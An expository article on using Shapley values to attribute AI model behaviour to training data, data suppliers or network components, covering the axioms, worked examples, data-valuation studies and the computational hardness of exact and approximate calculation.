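# Shapley values for tracing AI behaviour to training data and model components, and how far their computational hardness limits audits

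## What is a Shapley value, and what would an audit of an AI system use it for?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a result among the participants who produced it together. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve together and how they might share the proceeds. Economists use it to divide profits and costs, and political scientists use it to measure the power of parties in a parliament. Machine-learning researchers have long used it to measure how much each input feature, such as a patient's age, matters to a model's predictions, and in 2019 they began applying it to training data. In an audit of an AI system, the participants can be training documents, data suppliers or parts of a neural network, and the result is something the finished model does, such as answering test questions correctly or imitating a particular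 painter.

An auditor looking for the cause of a model's behaviour wants a division of this kind, but it is hard to compute. The definition uses every possible subset of the participants, and each additional participant doubles the number of subsets.

### The definition

The definition starts with a finite set $N$ of $n$ players, and any subset $S$ of them is a coalition. A utility function $v$ assigns a number $v(S)$ to every coalition. If the players are training documents, $v(S)$ could be the test score of a model trained only on the documents in $S$. By convention, the empty coalition has utility zero. When player $i$ joins a coalition $S$, the utility changes by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, and this change is the player's marginal contribution to $S$.

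A player has one marginal contribution for each coalition of the others, $2^{n-1}$ in all, and these can differ widely. The Shapley value is a particular average of them. Imagine the players entering a room one at a time, with all $n!$ orders equally likely, and credit each player with the change in utility at the moment of entry. Averaging over the orders gives

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \right],$$

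where $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players who precede $i$ in the order $\pi$. Many orders put the same coalition $S$ ahead of $i$: the members of $S$ can enter in $|S|!$ ways and the players after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways. Collecting those orders turns the formula into a sum over subsets:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right].$$

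Each coalition size from 0 to $n-1$ gets the same total weight, $1/n$, which is split evenly among the coalitions of that size. The two formulas always give the same value. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* that the version with orders is easier to use for estimating the value by random sampling.

Contribution in this sense has little to do with size. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) describes a parliament of 100 seats that passes laws with 51 votes. Two parties hold 46 seats each, one holds 5, and three hold one each. Any two of the three biggest parties form a majority, and the one-seat parties can never turn a losing coalition into a winning one. So the party with 5 seats gets a third of the power, the same as each party with 46. Similarly, a small supplier of training data can contribute as much as a much larger one.

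### The axioms

Shapley did not start from the average. He started from conditions that a fair division should meet, and derived the formula from them. In their usual modern form there are four:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the whole, $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N)$.
- *Symmetry*: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every coalition $S$ containing neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$.
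- *Null player*: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every coalition $S$, then $\phi_i = 0$.
- *Additivity*: for two utility functions $v$ and $w$ over the same players, $\phi_i(v+w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$.

Shapley proved that the average above is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms for every possible utility function. His own list had three axioms. Sobolev reproduces it in *Shapley value*, with efficiency worded to cover null players too. Serrano finds it surprising that marginal contributions come out of the proof, since hardly anything in the axioms suggests them.

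Additivity is the hardest axiom to justify on grounds of fairness, and Serrano treats it as a mathematical convenience. In 1985 the economist Peyton Young derived the Shapley value without it. He replaced additivity and the null-player axiom with the requirement that a player whose marginal contributions are the same in two games gets the same share in both. Additivity is still useful for work on AI models. A model's score on a test is a sum over test questions, so an auditor can compute a document's value for each question separately and add the results.

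### Three documents and one behaviour

Suppose document A describes a procedure using code names, and documents B and C each contain the key to the code. A model can explain the procedure in plain language only if its training set includes A and at least one of B and C. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if a model trained on $S$ shows this behaviour and 0 otherwise. Then $v$ equals 1 for {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}, and 0 for the other five coalitions.

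With three players there are six orders. In each, one document completes the recipe and takes the whole credit.

| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Shapley value** | **2/3** | **1/6** | **1/6** |

The subset formula gives the same numbers. B makes a difference to one coalition only, {A}, and that coalition has weight $1!\,1!/3! = 1/6$.

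Another way to look for causes, which takes much less computation, is to measure each player's leave-one-out effect, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$. This is how far the utility falls when only that player is removed from the full set. The effect is 1 for A, since nothing works without A. It is 0 for both B and C, because removing either one leaves the other in place.

An auditor relying on leave-one-out would therefore name A as the only cause and clear both keys, B and C, even though deleting B and C together removes the behaviour completely. Their zeros correctly measure the effect of deleting one document while keeping all the others. Leave-one-out tests each document against only that one coalition, where a document with a substitute makes no difference.

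More substitutes make the contrast sharper. With $k$ interchangeable keys instead of two, A goes without credit only when it arrives before all of them, which happens in one order out of $k+1$. A's Shapley value is then $k/(k+1)$ and each key's is $1/(k(k+1))$. With a hundred keys, each gets about one ten-thousandth. The Shapley values of interchangeable causes stay above zero, but they can be so small that only a precise estimate can distinguish them from zero.

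Large training sets contain many near-copies, so this case is common. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, analyse a model in which training points fall into groups of $m$ interchangeable members, and any one member teaches the learner as much as the whole group. If each group has at least two members, every point has a leave-one-out effect of exactly zero. The Shapley value gives each member $1/m$ of its group's worth. The theorem assumes an idealised learner, but *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) shows the same behaviour with a small neural network on a toy dataset. Only the point that is alone in its cluster has a non-zero leave-one-out effect, and it also has the highest Shapley value. The problem also arises inside a model. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) notes that if two internal representations play the same critical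 role and either would be enough, both get a leave-one-out score of zero, while their Shapley values are equal and positive.

### From game theory to machine learning

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) credits two groups with bringing the Shapley value to training data, both in 2019. Both were concerned with payment for data. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, were building a data market with a large American hospital. Patients would submit parts of their medical records, analysts would pay to train a model on them, and the market needed a way to split the payment. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, begin from a similar case, a heart disease classifier trained on the histories of a thousand patients. They treat training as a cooperative game in which the data points are the players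 and the model's performance is the reward.

Ghorbani and Zou also compared the Shapley value with leave-one-out for finding mislabelled data. They mislabelled part of three training sets, then inspected the points from least to most valuable under each measure. Inspecting by Shapley value turned up the bad labels early in all three cases. Leave-one-out did reasonably well with logistic regression, but with a naive Bayes spam filter and a small image network it was about as good as inspecting points at random. The models were trained on one to three thousand examples, so the experiment supports choosing the Shapley value but provides little evidence about large models.

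Their theoretical argument leaves out efficiency and wrongly states that symmetry, the null-player condition and additivity fix the formula up to a constant factor. Leave-one-out satisfies all three, and so does the Banzhaf value, which averages a player's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the others with equal weight. In the example with the code, the Banzhaf values are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 5/4 and are not a constant multiple of the Shapley values. Leave-one-out scores can instead fall short of the total. If either key alone were enough to produce the behaviour, both keys would score 0 and the behaviour would appear to have no cause. Efficiency rules these alternatives out, and Jia and colleagues do include it, under the name of group rationality. The axiomatic case for the Shapley value therefore relies heavily on the requirement that the shares add up to the total.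 That requirement is natural for dividing a payment, but it needs a separate defence when the shares are used as a causal finding.

A year later, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) turned from data to the model itself, where others had already used Shapley values to prune fairly small networks. In *Neuron Shapley*, they treated the filters of Inception-v3, a large image classifier, as the players. Filters are small pattern detectors that the network applies across an image, and Inception-v3 has 17,216 of them ahead of its output layer. To evaluate a coalition, they left its filters alone and froze every other filter at its average output, so that it no longer carried information about the image, without retraining the model. Freezing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, whereas freezing twenty random filters left it unchanged.

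### Three questions for an auditor

The Shapley value is defined for an AI system only after someone has chosen the players and the utility function, and different audits call for different choices.

An auditor might want to know which training documents caused a behaviour. The players are then the documents, and $v(S)$ measures how strongly a model trained only on $S$ shows the behaviour, for example the probability it assigns to a particular harmful answer. Ghorbani and Zou stress that a data point's value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training set.

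Auditors can also use Shapley values to decide which source deserves payment or blame. The players are then owners or suppliers, each with a whole collection of data. In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) propose using Shapley values to set copyright owners' royalties. Their utility is the logarithm of the probability that a model trained on the coalition's data would generate the exact image or text a user received, measured against a model trained only on public-domain material. Each owner's royalty share is their Shapley value divided by the sum of everyone's, with negative values set to zero. In a test on text, they fine-tuned (further trained) a language model of 410 million parameters on different combinations of five collections. For a medical abstract, the collection of medical abstracts had the highest value, and a collection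 of full medical papers also scored high. Wikipedia had a small positive value, and the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament had a negative one.

A negative value can point to a source worth examining without showing that anyone did something wrong. Ghorbani and Zou treated 22 British health centres as players in a model that predicts colon cancer. The Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value, meaning that adding its patients made predictions worse on average. They suspected that this was because its population was different. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but the diagnosed and healthy patients in Nottingham did not differ significantly in age.

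Auditors can also use Shapley values to find which components of a model produce a behaviour. The players are parts of the trained model, such as filters or neurons, and $v(S)$ is the model's performance with every part outside $S$ disabled. Performance can be measured by something other than accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou also used Shapley values to find the few filters behind a face-recognition model's errors on Black women, and disabling those filters reduced the disparity with little loss of overall accuracy. Engineers can use such a result to decide which components to change, but it doesn't identify the training data that caused the behaviour.

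| Audit question | Players | One query |
|---|---|---|
| Which documents caused the behaviour? | Training documents | A training run |
| Which source deserves payment or blame? | Owners or suppliers of data | A training or fine-tuning run |
| Which component carries it out? | Parts of the trained model | A forward pass |

### What a query costs

A query is one evaluation of $v$ on a single coalition. The total compute an audit needs is the number of queries times the compute each query takes.

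When the players are documents or sources, a query generally means training a new model on the coalition's data and then testing it. Lin and colleagues estimate that one such evaluation takes anywhere from hours to months, compared with milliseconds in the classical applications of game theory. Training also involves chance, so two runs on the same data can differ, and a careful auditor would average several runs per coalition. Wang and colleagues consider this noise minor when each player owns a large collection but serious when each player is a single data point, as in an audit of individual documents. When the players are components, a query needs only a forward pass, in which the trained model processes an input once with some parts disabled. Measuring accuracy takes a batch of these passes, which is still far less work than training.

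Calculating Shapley values exactly from the formula requires querying all $2^n$ coalitions. The three documents need 8 queries and four copyright owners need 16, which is feasible for a developer if each query is a short fine-tuning run. The 22 health centres need 4,194,304. The number of coalitions of Inception-v3's filters has more than 5,000 digits, which is too many to evaluate however fast each forward pass is. Leave-one-out needs only $n+1$ queries for all players together, which explains much of its appeal.

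### The vocabulary of hardness

The number of coalitions makes the obvious method slow, but a faster method may exist. In the example with $k$ interchangeable keys, a one-line formula gives the answer even though there are $2^{k+1}$ coalitions. Computer scientists have a few standard terms for problems that are hard whatever method is used.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. An algorithm that takes exponential time, such as $2^n$, soon becomes impractical as $n$ grows. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Finding a set of at most ten documents that sets off a behaviour is one of these checkable problems when $v$ is quick to compute, because a proposed set is easy to test even though finding one may be difficult.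 A problem is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp-P-hard") if it is at least as hard as *counting* all the solutions to any of these checkable problems, which can be far harder than finding one solution.

When a behaviour is either present or absent and more data never removes it, a document's Shapley value is a weighted count of the coalitions that gain the behaviour when the document is added. For document A those are {B}, {C} and {B, C}. Jia and colleagues note that in its most general form the exact calculation can be #P-complete, which means that it is #P-hard and is itself a counting problem in #P. This describes the worst case over a whole class of utility functions, and the calculation can still be easy for particular kinds of $v$.

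An auditor may accept an approximate answer, and then it matters whether the error limit is additive or multiplicative. An additive limit means the estimate can be off by at most a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.05, the estimate for document B, whose true value is 1/6 (about 0.167), could be anywhere from 0.117 to 0.217. A multiplicative limit is a fixed percentage of the true value, so a limit of 10% would put the estimate for B between 0.150 and 0.183.

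The two guarantees look similar for B but are very different for small values. Suppose a million documents share a total value of 1 and none has a negative value. At most a hundred of them can have a value of 0.01 or more, so an algorithm that always outputs zero achieves an additive error of 0.01 on all the others, even though its output is uninformative. A multiplicative guarantee rules this out, because no factor turns a positive number into zero. It also requires the algorithm to return exactly zero when the true value is zero, which is demanding for an approximation because it means determining whether a document matters to any coalition.

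The usual standard for a good multiplicative approximation is a fully polynomial-time randomized approximation scheme (FPRAS). Given a tolerance $\varepsilon$, this randomized algorithm returns, with high probability, an answer within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$ of the true value. Its running time must be polynomial in both the input size and $1/\varepsilon$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the running time by a bounded factor.

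## When can Shapley values be computed exactly?

Whether an exact Shapley value can be computed in practice depends largely on the utility function $v$ and what the auditor knows about it. An auditor who can only submit coalitions and receive their values needs exponentially many queries to compute the Shapley value exactly. An auditor who also has a description of how $v$ works, such as a formula or a program, may find a faster method. Researchers have found faster methods for several simple kinds of $v$, and some of these take only a few lines of arithmetic. For many other kinds, they have proved that no polynomial-time method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

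### Queries alone

In the subset formula, the utility $v(T)$ of every non-empty coalition $T$ affects every player's Shapley value, with a positive coefficient for members of $T$ and a negative one for all other players. If an algorithm stops with a single non-empty coalition $T$ unqueried, two utility functions can agree on every coalition it queried and differ only at $T$. Every player's Shapley value then differs between the two functions, but the algorithm has received the same answers for both, so its output is wrong for at least one of them. Computing even one player's exact value therefore takes $2^n-1$ queries.

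Randomizing the algorithm does not help much, because an algorithm that queries half of the coalitions will miss a change at a randomly chosen coalition half of the time.

Some general knowledge about $v$ helps, but it can still leave too many coalitions to query. Suppose 22 suppliers provided the training data, and the auditor knows that the behaviour is either present or absent and that adding data never removes it. Coalitions of fewer than 11 suppliers might never show the behaviour, those of more than 11 might always show it, and those of exactly 11 might follow no pattern. The auditor would then have to query all 705,432 coalitions of exactly 11 suppliers.

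This argument applies whenever an auditor treats training as a black box. It doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, and faster computers would shorten each query without reducing the number of queries needed.

### Short descriptions

A program that trains a model on $S$ and tests it also describes $v$, and is far shorter than a list of $2^n$ utilities. Someone who can read the program might see a pattern that makes most queries unnecessary. Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, showed how much the difficulty of exact computation depends on the kind of description.

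In their main example, the players are cities, and each highway between two cities earns a fixed income. The utility of a coalition is the total income of the highways with both ends in it. A city's Shapley value is then half the income of the highways that end there. This is because additivity lets us treat each highway as a separate game. The two cities at its ends are symmetric, so they split its income equally, and the other cities are null players, so they get nothing. For $n$ cities, the calculation takes about $n^2$ additions. It would be just as easy for training data if a model's score were a sum of separate effects from pairs of documents. If the effects came from groups of $k$ documents, each document would get $1/k$ of the effect of each group it belongs to.

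Deng and Papadimitriou contrast this with weighted majority games. Each player has a positive whole number as its weight, and a coalition has utility 1 if it holds more than half of the total weight and 0 otherwise. The parliament in the previous section is an example. These games also crudely model a behaviour that appears once a training set contains enough material supporting it. Although $n$ weights fully describe the game, computing a Shapley value from them is #P-complete.

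The proof shows by reduction that a fast method for computing Shapley values could also solve a counting problem known to be #P-complete. Given whole numbers $a_1, \dots, a_m$ with an even total $M$, the problem is to count the subsets that add up to $M/2$. It stays #P-complete even if all these subsets are known to have the same size $k$.

Turn each number into a player with that weight, and add one extra player with weight 1. The total is now $M+1$, so a coalition needs a weight of at least $M/2+1$ to win. The extra player turns a losing coalition into a winning one only if the coalition's weight is exactly $M/2$, which means that the coalition is a solution to the counting problem. Every solution has size $k$ and so has the same coefficient in the subset formula. This gives

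$$\phi_{\text{extra}} = \frac{k!\,(m-k)!}{(m+1)!} \times (\text{number of solutions}).$$

For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, the subsets that add up to 5 are {1, 4} and {2, 3}. The extra player's value is $2 \times 2!\,2!/5! = 1/15$. Someone who knew only the value could divide it by $2!\,2!/5! = 1/30$ to recover the number of subsets, 2.

Shapley values are still easy to compute for games with small weights. An algorithm can add the players one at a time, filling in a table that counts the coalitions of each size and total weight. This table is small for a parliament of 100 seats, but it grows with the weights themselves, not with the number of digits needed to write them down, and a weight with 60 binary digits can be around $10^{18}$. Such an algorithm is called pseudo-polynomial. Hardness results of this type therefore do not rule out fast methods when the numbers are small or can be rounded.

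Deng and Papadimitriou caution that hardness carries over from a special class of games to any broader class that includes it, but an easy method may not. Computing Shapley values for a class of training procedures that can express a weighted vote is therefore at least as hard as computing them for weighted majority games, and the highway result does not apply to that class.

### Input features

Much of the later work on machine learning concerns the Shapley values of a single input's features, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee named SHAP scores in 2017. The utility $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when the features in $S$ keep their actual values and the rest vary at random. The empty coalition's utility is then the average output instead of zero, so the scores add up to the output for this input minus the average.

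A SHAP score combines exponentially many utilities, each of which is an average over many possible inputs. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that combining them adds almost no difficulty if the features are independent. In that case, computing the scores is as hard as computing the model's expected output, up to a polynomial factor.

One direction is immediate: subtracting the sum of the scores from the model's output gives its expected output. For the other direction, choose a number $z > 0$ and generate random inputs as follows. Each feature independently keeps its actual value with probability $z/(1+z)$, and otherwise takes a random value from its usual distribution. The set of features kept in this way is $S$ with probability $z^{|S|}/(1+z)^n$. Writing $\mathbf{E}_z[F]$ for the expected output of the model $F$ on these inputs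 gives

$$(1+z)^n\, \mathbf{E}_z[F] = \sum_{k=0}^{n} z^k V_k,$$

where $V_k$ is the sum of $v(S)$ over all coalitions of size $k$. The features are still independent under this scheme, so a fast method for expected outputs can compute the left-hand side. Repeating the calculation with $n+1$ different values of $z$ produces $n+1$ linear equations, which determine $V_0, \dots, V_n$. To get the score of one feature, apply this procedure to the other features twice, once with the chosen feature fixed at its actual value and once with it left random. The Shapley coefficients depend only on coalition size, so these totals are all the formula needs.

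The theorem implies that SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees, and forests that average their trees' outputs. Computing them is #P-hard for logistic regression, naive Bayes classifiers, and neural networks with sigmoid (S-shaped) activation functions. The result for logistic regression is surprising, since the model only passes a weighted sum through a sigmoid function. The proof again uses the problem of counting the ways to split a list of numbers into two halves with equal sums.

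*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) shows that SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time for classifiers built from logic gates if the features are independent and the circuit is both decomposable and deterministic. In a decomposable circuit, the inputs to each AND gate depend on separate features, so their probabilities multiply. In a deterministic circuit, the inputs to each OR gate can never be true together, so their probabilities add. One pass through such a circuit therefore gives the probability of a "yes", and a more elaborate algorithm gives the SHAP scores. If either property is missing, the problem is #P-hard. Under a mild condition, computing SHAP scores for a class of classifiers is at least as hard as counting the inputs that a classifier in that class accepts.

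Binary decision trees have both properties. Arenas and colleagues also mention later work that translated small binary neural networks into such circuits and then computed exact scores. The translation is then the hard step, because it cannot be fast for every network unless #P-hard counting problems can also be solved quickly.

Feature independence is a strong assumption, and without it SHAP scores can be hard to compute even for trivial models. Van den Broeck and colleagues studied a model that outputs the value of one feature, with data in which all the other features depend only on that one. Deciding whether a SHAP score exceeds a given threshold is then NP-hard. Computing SHAP scores is also #P-hard when the distribution is the rows of an actual dataset, even though the model's expected output can be computed in one pass over the rows.

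This result depends on what it means for a feature to be missing. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares the original definition with two others. Interventional SHAP draws the missing features at random without regard to the values of the features in $S$, and baseline SHAP replaces them with fixed reference values. Both can be computed in polynomial time for decision trees, even when the features depend on one another through a hidden Markov model, a standard model of sequences. Computing Shapley values under the original definition is #P-hard in that setting. Popular software usually computes the interventional version, so even an exact score from it can differ from the value under the original definition.

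### Neural networks

Baseline SHAP is the simplest of the three versions and needs no averaging over random inputs. It resembles an audit of model components in which disabled parts keep a fixed output. However, Marzouk and colleagues proved that it is still hard to compute for networks with sigmoid activations and for recurrent networks (which process a sequence step by step) with ReLU activations (which replace negative numbers with zero).

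Their proof builds a weighted majority game out of neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum and responds strongly when the sum is high enough, which is nearly the rule of the game. Deciding whether a given player in such a game is a null player is co-NP-complete, which makes it as hard as confirming that a problem whose solutions can be checked quickly has none. Every other player has a positive Shapley value, so in the recurrent networks even deciding whether a value is above zero is hard. An auditor would have to decide this to clear a component of any role in a behaviour.

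The players in the proof are inputs, but the difficulty comes from the layers that process them. Units inside a network are inputs to the layers that follow, so choosing them as players does not avoid the difficulty if those layers are general enough to encode a weighted vote.

Exact Shapley values can become hard to compute when a tree ensemble takes a majority vote instead of averaging its trees' outputs. With averaging, additivity lets an auditor solve each tree separately. To show that majority voting is harder, Marzouk and colleagues start with a logical formula made of $m$ conditions on true-or-false features, with at most three features in each. They build one small tree per condition, which votes "yes" if its condition holds and an extra feature is switched on, and add $m-1$ trees that always vote "no". A majority of the $2m-1$ trees then requires a "yes" from every condition tree.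 The extra feature therefore has a positive baseline Shapley value exactly when some setting of the other features meets all the conditions, and deciding whether such a setting exists is an NP-complete problem.

All these proofs concern the worst case over a class of models, and they use networks built to encode hard problems. Shapley values could be easier to compute for a network trained on real data, but someone would have to find the structure that makes them easier and design an algorithm that uses it. None of these papers does so for a large language model.

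### Nearest neighbours

When the players are training examples, the best-known easy case is the $K$-nearest-neighbour model, which stores its training data and predicts a new point's label from the $K$ stored points closest to it. Training on a coalition only means deleting the other points, and the remaining points keep their order of distance from the new point. In a second 2019 paper, Jia and colleagues used this to compute the exact values of all $N$ training points in $O(N \log N)$ time, which grows only slightly faster than $N$.

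For $K=1$, we number the training points from nearest to farthest from one test point. Let $c_i$ be 1 if point $i$ has the same label as the test point and 0 otherwise. The nearest member of a coalition alone determines the prediction, so the coalition's utility is that member's $c_i$.

The farthest point, number $N$, makes a difference only if it arrives first. This happens in one order out of $N$, so $\phi_N = c_N/N$. Next, compare two points that are adjacent in the list, $i$ and $i+1$, by imagining that they compete for a single place in the order of arrival. No other point lies between them in distance, so it matters which of them gets the place only if none of the $i-1$ nearer points has arrived before it. The chance of that is $1/i$, and therefore

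$$\phi_i = \phi_{i+1} + \frac{c_i - c_{i+1}}{i}.$$

After sorting the points, the algorithm goes from the farthest to the nearest and does one small calculation at each step. Suppose there are four points and only the second-nearest has the wrong label. The farthest gets 1/4, and the third-nearest gets the same because its label is also correct. The second-nearest gets $1/4 - 1/2 = -1/4$, and the nearest gets $-1/4 + 1 = 3/4$. The four values add up to 1, the utility of the full set.

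With more neighbours, each of the $K$ nearest points casts a vote worth $1/K$. The place now matters if fewer than $K$ nearer points have arrived, which has probability $\min(K,i)/i$. The step becomes

$$\phi_i = \phi_{i+1} + \frac{c_i - c_{i+1}}{K} \cdot \frac{\min(K,i)}{i}.$$

By additivity, a point's value for a whole test set is the average of its values for the single test points.

### Weighted neighbours

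This shortcut fails for the many nearest-neighbour models that give closer points more weight. Regression, where the model predicts a number, was especially difficult because computing the weighted average of the neighbours' target values requires dividing by their total weight, which changes from one coalition to the next. Until 2026, the only exact method went through all possible sets of neighbours, which takes $O(N^K)$ time and is impractical even for $K=5$.

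*Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (Lyu and Peng, July 2026) gives a way to avoid this enumeration. The method first restricts the weights to $W$ evenly spaced levels, so that every weight is a whole number from 1 to $W$. For a set of neighbours, let $A$ be their total weight and $R$ the weighted sum of the differences between their targets and the correct answer. The prediction is off by $R/A$, so the utility under squared loss is $-R^2/A^2$.

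Their worked example has four training points with weights 2, 1, 1 and 2 and targets 6, 3, 8 and 4. The correct answer is 5, and $K=2$. Four of the six possible pairs have a total weight of 3, and their values of $R$ are 0, 5, −4 and 1. These four pairs all give different predictions, so an algorithm cannot count pairs with equal utility, as earlier methods for classification did. But the Shapley formula needs only the sum of their utilities, which is $-(0+25+16+1)/9$ because all four have the same denominator.

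The algorithm uses this idea to build up larger sets without listing them. For each group of sets with the same size and total weight, it stores the number of sets $n_0$, the sum $n_1$ of their $R$ values and the sum $n_2$ of their $R^2$ values. Adding a point with weighted difference $r$ to every set in the group changes each $R$ to $R+r$. The new sum of squares is

$$n_2 + 2r\,n_1 + r^2 n_0,$$

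so the three stored numbers are enough to update the group. There are at most $K$ sizes to track and about $KW$ total weights, which keeps the table small.

A training point affects a coalition's prediction only if it becomes one of the $K$ nearest, either because there is still room for it or because it replaces the farthest of the current $K$. In both cases the table supplies the sums of utilities that the Shapley formula needs. Each point needs a table that leaves it out, but building $N$ separate tables would take time proportional to $N^2$, so Lyu and Peng build shared tables that include every point and subtract one point at a time. They trace the subtraction step to a 1962 paper by Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley on the American electoral college.

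After sorting, the total time is $O(WK^2N)$. With $K=5$ and eight weight levels, 100,000 synthetic training points took 8.5 seconds per test point. At 10,000 points, sharing tables instead of keeping them separate reduced the time from 71.5 seconds to 0.87 seconds. The method also works for classification and, with different coefficients, for other averages of marginal contributions, such as the Banzhaf value.

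Rounding the weights has a cost of its own. On real data, the ranking with eight levels had an average rank correlation of 0.96 with the ranking for the original weights, and 0.89 in the worst case. Lyu and Peng therefore give a second algorithm, which needs no rounding. It uses the identity

$$\frac{1}{A^2} = \int_0^\infty t\,e^{-tA}\,dt.$$

Because $A$ is a sum of weights, $e^{-tA}$ is a product with one factor per neighbour, so the algorithm no longer has to group sets by total weight. It approximates the integral using a limited number of values of $t$. The result is approximate, with an error below any additive limit the user chooses, at least in exact arithmetic.

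### Where hardness returns

The grouping method becomes slow when the weights need many digits, because $W$ doubles with every additional binary digit. Lyu and Peng proved that no exact method can avoid this slowdown in general. For every $n \ge 18$, they construct a dataset of $n+1$ points, with weights of at most $n$ binary digits and all points counted as neighbours. One point's value, written as a fraction in lowest terms, has a denominator of at least $2^{n-1}$ binary digits. With 41 points, writing down that denominator would take about 69 gigabytes. The proof does not depend on any unproved assumption, but the limit matters little in practice because an estimate correct to $n$ binary digits takes only polynomial time.

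Basing the utility on absolute instead of squared error makes the exact value #P-hard to compute, even without weights. The square of a sum expands into terms for single points and pairs of points, much like the incomes in the highway game. An absolute value does not split up this way, so adding up absolute errors requires knowing how many coalitions predict too high and how many too low, which again involves counting subset sums. The proof allows targets that are whole numbers with many digits and a $K$ that grows with the size of the dataset. For a fixed small $K$, the old enumeration still runs in polynomial time, and if the targets lie on a coarse grid, Lyu and Peng have a faster method.

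Switching from the Shapley value to the Banzhaf value does not remove the hardness. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues, 2026) proves, by a reduction from weighted majority games, that computing exact Banzhaf values is #P-hard for nearest-neighbour classifiers with weighted votes. The connection is clearest when every training point counts as a neighbour, because the prediction is then a weighted majority vote. Without weights, the paper's algorithm takes $O(NK^2)$ time for $N$ training points and $K$ neighbours. With whole-number weights, the time also grows with the largest possible total weight of the neighbours, so the algorithm is pseudo-polynomial. Hard cases need both many neighbours and weights with many digits, and practical classifiers can usually avoid this combination.

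### What a nearest-neighbour stand-in leaves out

These algorithms are exact for nearest-neighbour models, but few systems that need an audit are nearest-neighbour models. The usual workaround is to pass the training examples through a pretrained network and compute Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour model that measures distances between the network's internal representations of them. Lyu and Peng describe this as one of the most practical methods of data valuation. The resulting values are exact for the substitute model, but no theorem limits how far they may be from the original model's Shapley values.

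The pretrained representations stay fixed when examples leave the coalition. An example can therefore get credit for being close to the test point, but not for shaping the representations that made it close. For a language model, the Shapley values could therefore leave out much of what training does.

The stand-in also cannot represent some kinds of joint cause. In the earlier example with coded instructions, documents A and B produce the behaviour only together. A nearest-neighbour classifier cannot reproduce this, because a document with zero utility on its own must have the wrong label, and two documents with the wrong label cannot produce a correct prediction. The classifier also needs a label for every training document, which an auditor of a language model would have to choose.

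The stand-in can also give credit to irrelevant data. In a small coalition, even a remote point may be among the nearest neighbours, which is why the farthest of the four points above received 1/4. When Zhang and colleagues added randomly labelled points to a toy dataset, far from the test points, the total Shapley value of the original points fell by more than 25%. The original points' Banzhaf values did not change, and the added points all had Banzhaf values of zero.

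The exact algorithms are still useful for finding examples to examine more closely, and they give the true Shapley values when the deployed system itself predicts from nearest neighbours. An auditor who claims that a document caused a language model's behaviour needs separate evidence from that model.

### The assumptions behind the results

Each hardness proof applies only under certain conditions, and most rule out a polynomial-time algorithm only if a conjecture also holds. The conjecture FP ≠ #P is that some counting problems lie outside FP, the class of functions computable in polynomial time.

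| Result | Conditions | Conjecture needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values need $2^n-1$ queries | $v$ is an unrestricted black box | None |
| Weighted majority games (Deng and Papadimitriou) | Weights may have many digits | FP ≠ #P |
| SHAP for logistic regression and sigmoid networks (Van den Broeck and colleagues) | Hard even with independent features | FP ≠ #P |
| Baseline SHAP for neural networks (Marzouk and colleagues) | Sigmoid or recurrent ReLU networks, worst case | P ≠ NP |
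| Exponentially long values (Lyu and Peng) | Long weights, all points are neighbours | None |
| Nearest neighbours with absolute loss (Lyu and Peng) | Long targets, $K$ grows with $N$ | FP ≠ #P |
| Banzhaf values of nearest-neighbour classifiers (Zhang and colleagues) | Long weights, many neighbours | FP ≠ #P |

P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time cannot be solved in polynomial time. It implies FP ≠ #P, because counting solutions also reveals whether any exist. Nobody has proved the converse, so the #P-hardness results rely on the safer conjecture, FP ≠ #P.

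Both were still open in late November 2026. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. They also quote the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who had just written that he felt a proof was "not far".

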